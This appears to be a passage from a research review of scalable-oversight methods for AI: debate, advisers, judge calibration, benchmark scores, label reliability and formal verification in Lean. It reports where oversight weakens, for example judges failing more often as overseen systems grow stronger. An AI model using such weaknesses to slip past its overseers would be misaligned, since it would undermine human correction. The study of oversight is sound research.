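In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had judges assess 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. The judges' confidence had a Brier score of 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after listening to a single adviser. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after hearing one adviser. Both groups were overconfident, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

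In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and made sure that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. In a pooled sample, 61% of all judgments after debate were right, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These confident judgments were more reliable, but still overconfident by at least 10 points if we read the scores as percentages.

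Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. An early version of GPT-3.5 answered three quarters of the questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, so participants would have done better to accept all of its answers. In another study, participants who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, so more checking can increase overconfidence.

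A judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of such oversight methods. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who believes everything a model says will do well without checking anything, as long as the model is usually truthful. They also object to using a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time as the comparison, because a judge who hears both sides is to be expected to do better.

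Researchers have proposed measuring how much a method favors truth over falsehood. If a judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 when a model argues for it, and gives the wrong answer 0.6 when the model argues for that, the score is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 = 0.29$. The score is zero if the judge always believes the model. In a small test on school mathematics problems, with an AI system as the judge, debate had the highest score. The researchers caution that methods may do well only in areas where the answers are available.

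### How good are the new labels?

Judgments made with such help are still unreliable as labels. Suppose people are equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers. With the accuracy Carro and colleagues measured after debate, they would approve about 58% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones. A 2-point error in the approval rate would become a 13-point error in the model's estimated accuracy, even after correcting for the judges' mistakes. With the accuracy from Rahman and colleagues, the error would be 5 points.

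Combining judgments helps somewhat. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, accuracy after debate rose to 65%. Weaker AI models are less dependable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

Stronger models may also be harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who compared four settings, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in programs. In every setting, judges succeeded less often as the system they oversaw became stronger. Judges may therefore make more errors with later models than in tests with today's.

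Formal proof gives much more reliable labels and can correct those that experts have accepted. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that translated the main theorems of seven research papers into Lean and proved them there, exposing a gap in a published proof from a leading theoretical computer science conference.

Translation into formal statements remains a weak point, as it was in the conjecture study. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions for an AI system that list a wrong or trivially true formal statement as the most common failure. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. It claimed success on 56% of the target statements in one of them, but a critic quoted in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that none was accurate.

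Each method also works only for certain questions. Formal proof can verify a theorem but not a medical diagnosis, while debate suits arguments with steps that people can check, and online research suits claims with good written evidence. Testing a model only on such questions can make its confidence look more reliable than it is, as can testing it only on questions that people settle later.

New labels allow a better test than an artificial limit does. Before a new tool makes it possible to check some answers, researchers could record the model's confidence in those answers and predict its calibration from easier questions. Developers could not have trained the model on labels that didn't exist, so a successful prediction would show that the method had worked on questions no one could check at the time, at least for the kinds the tool could later settle.
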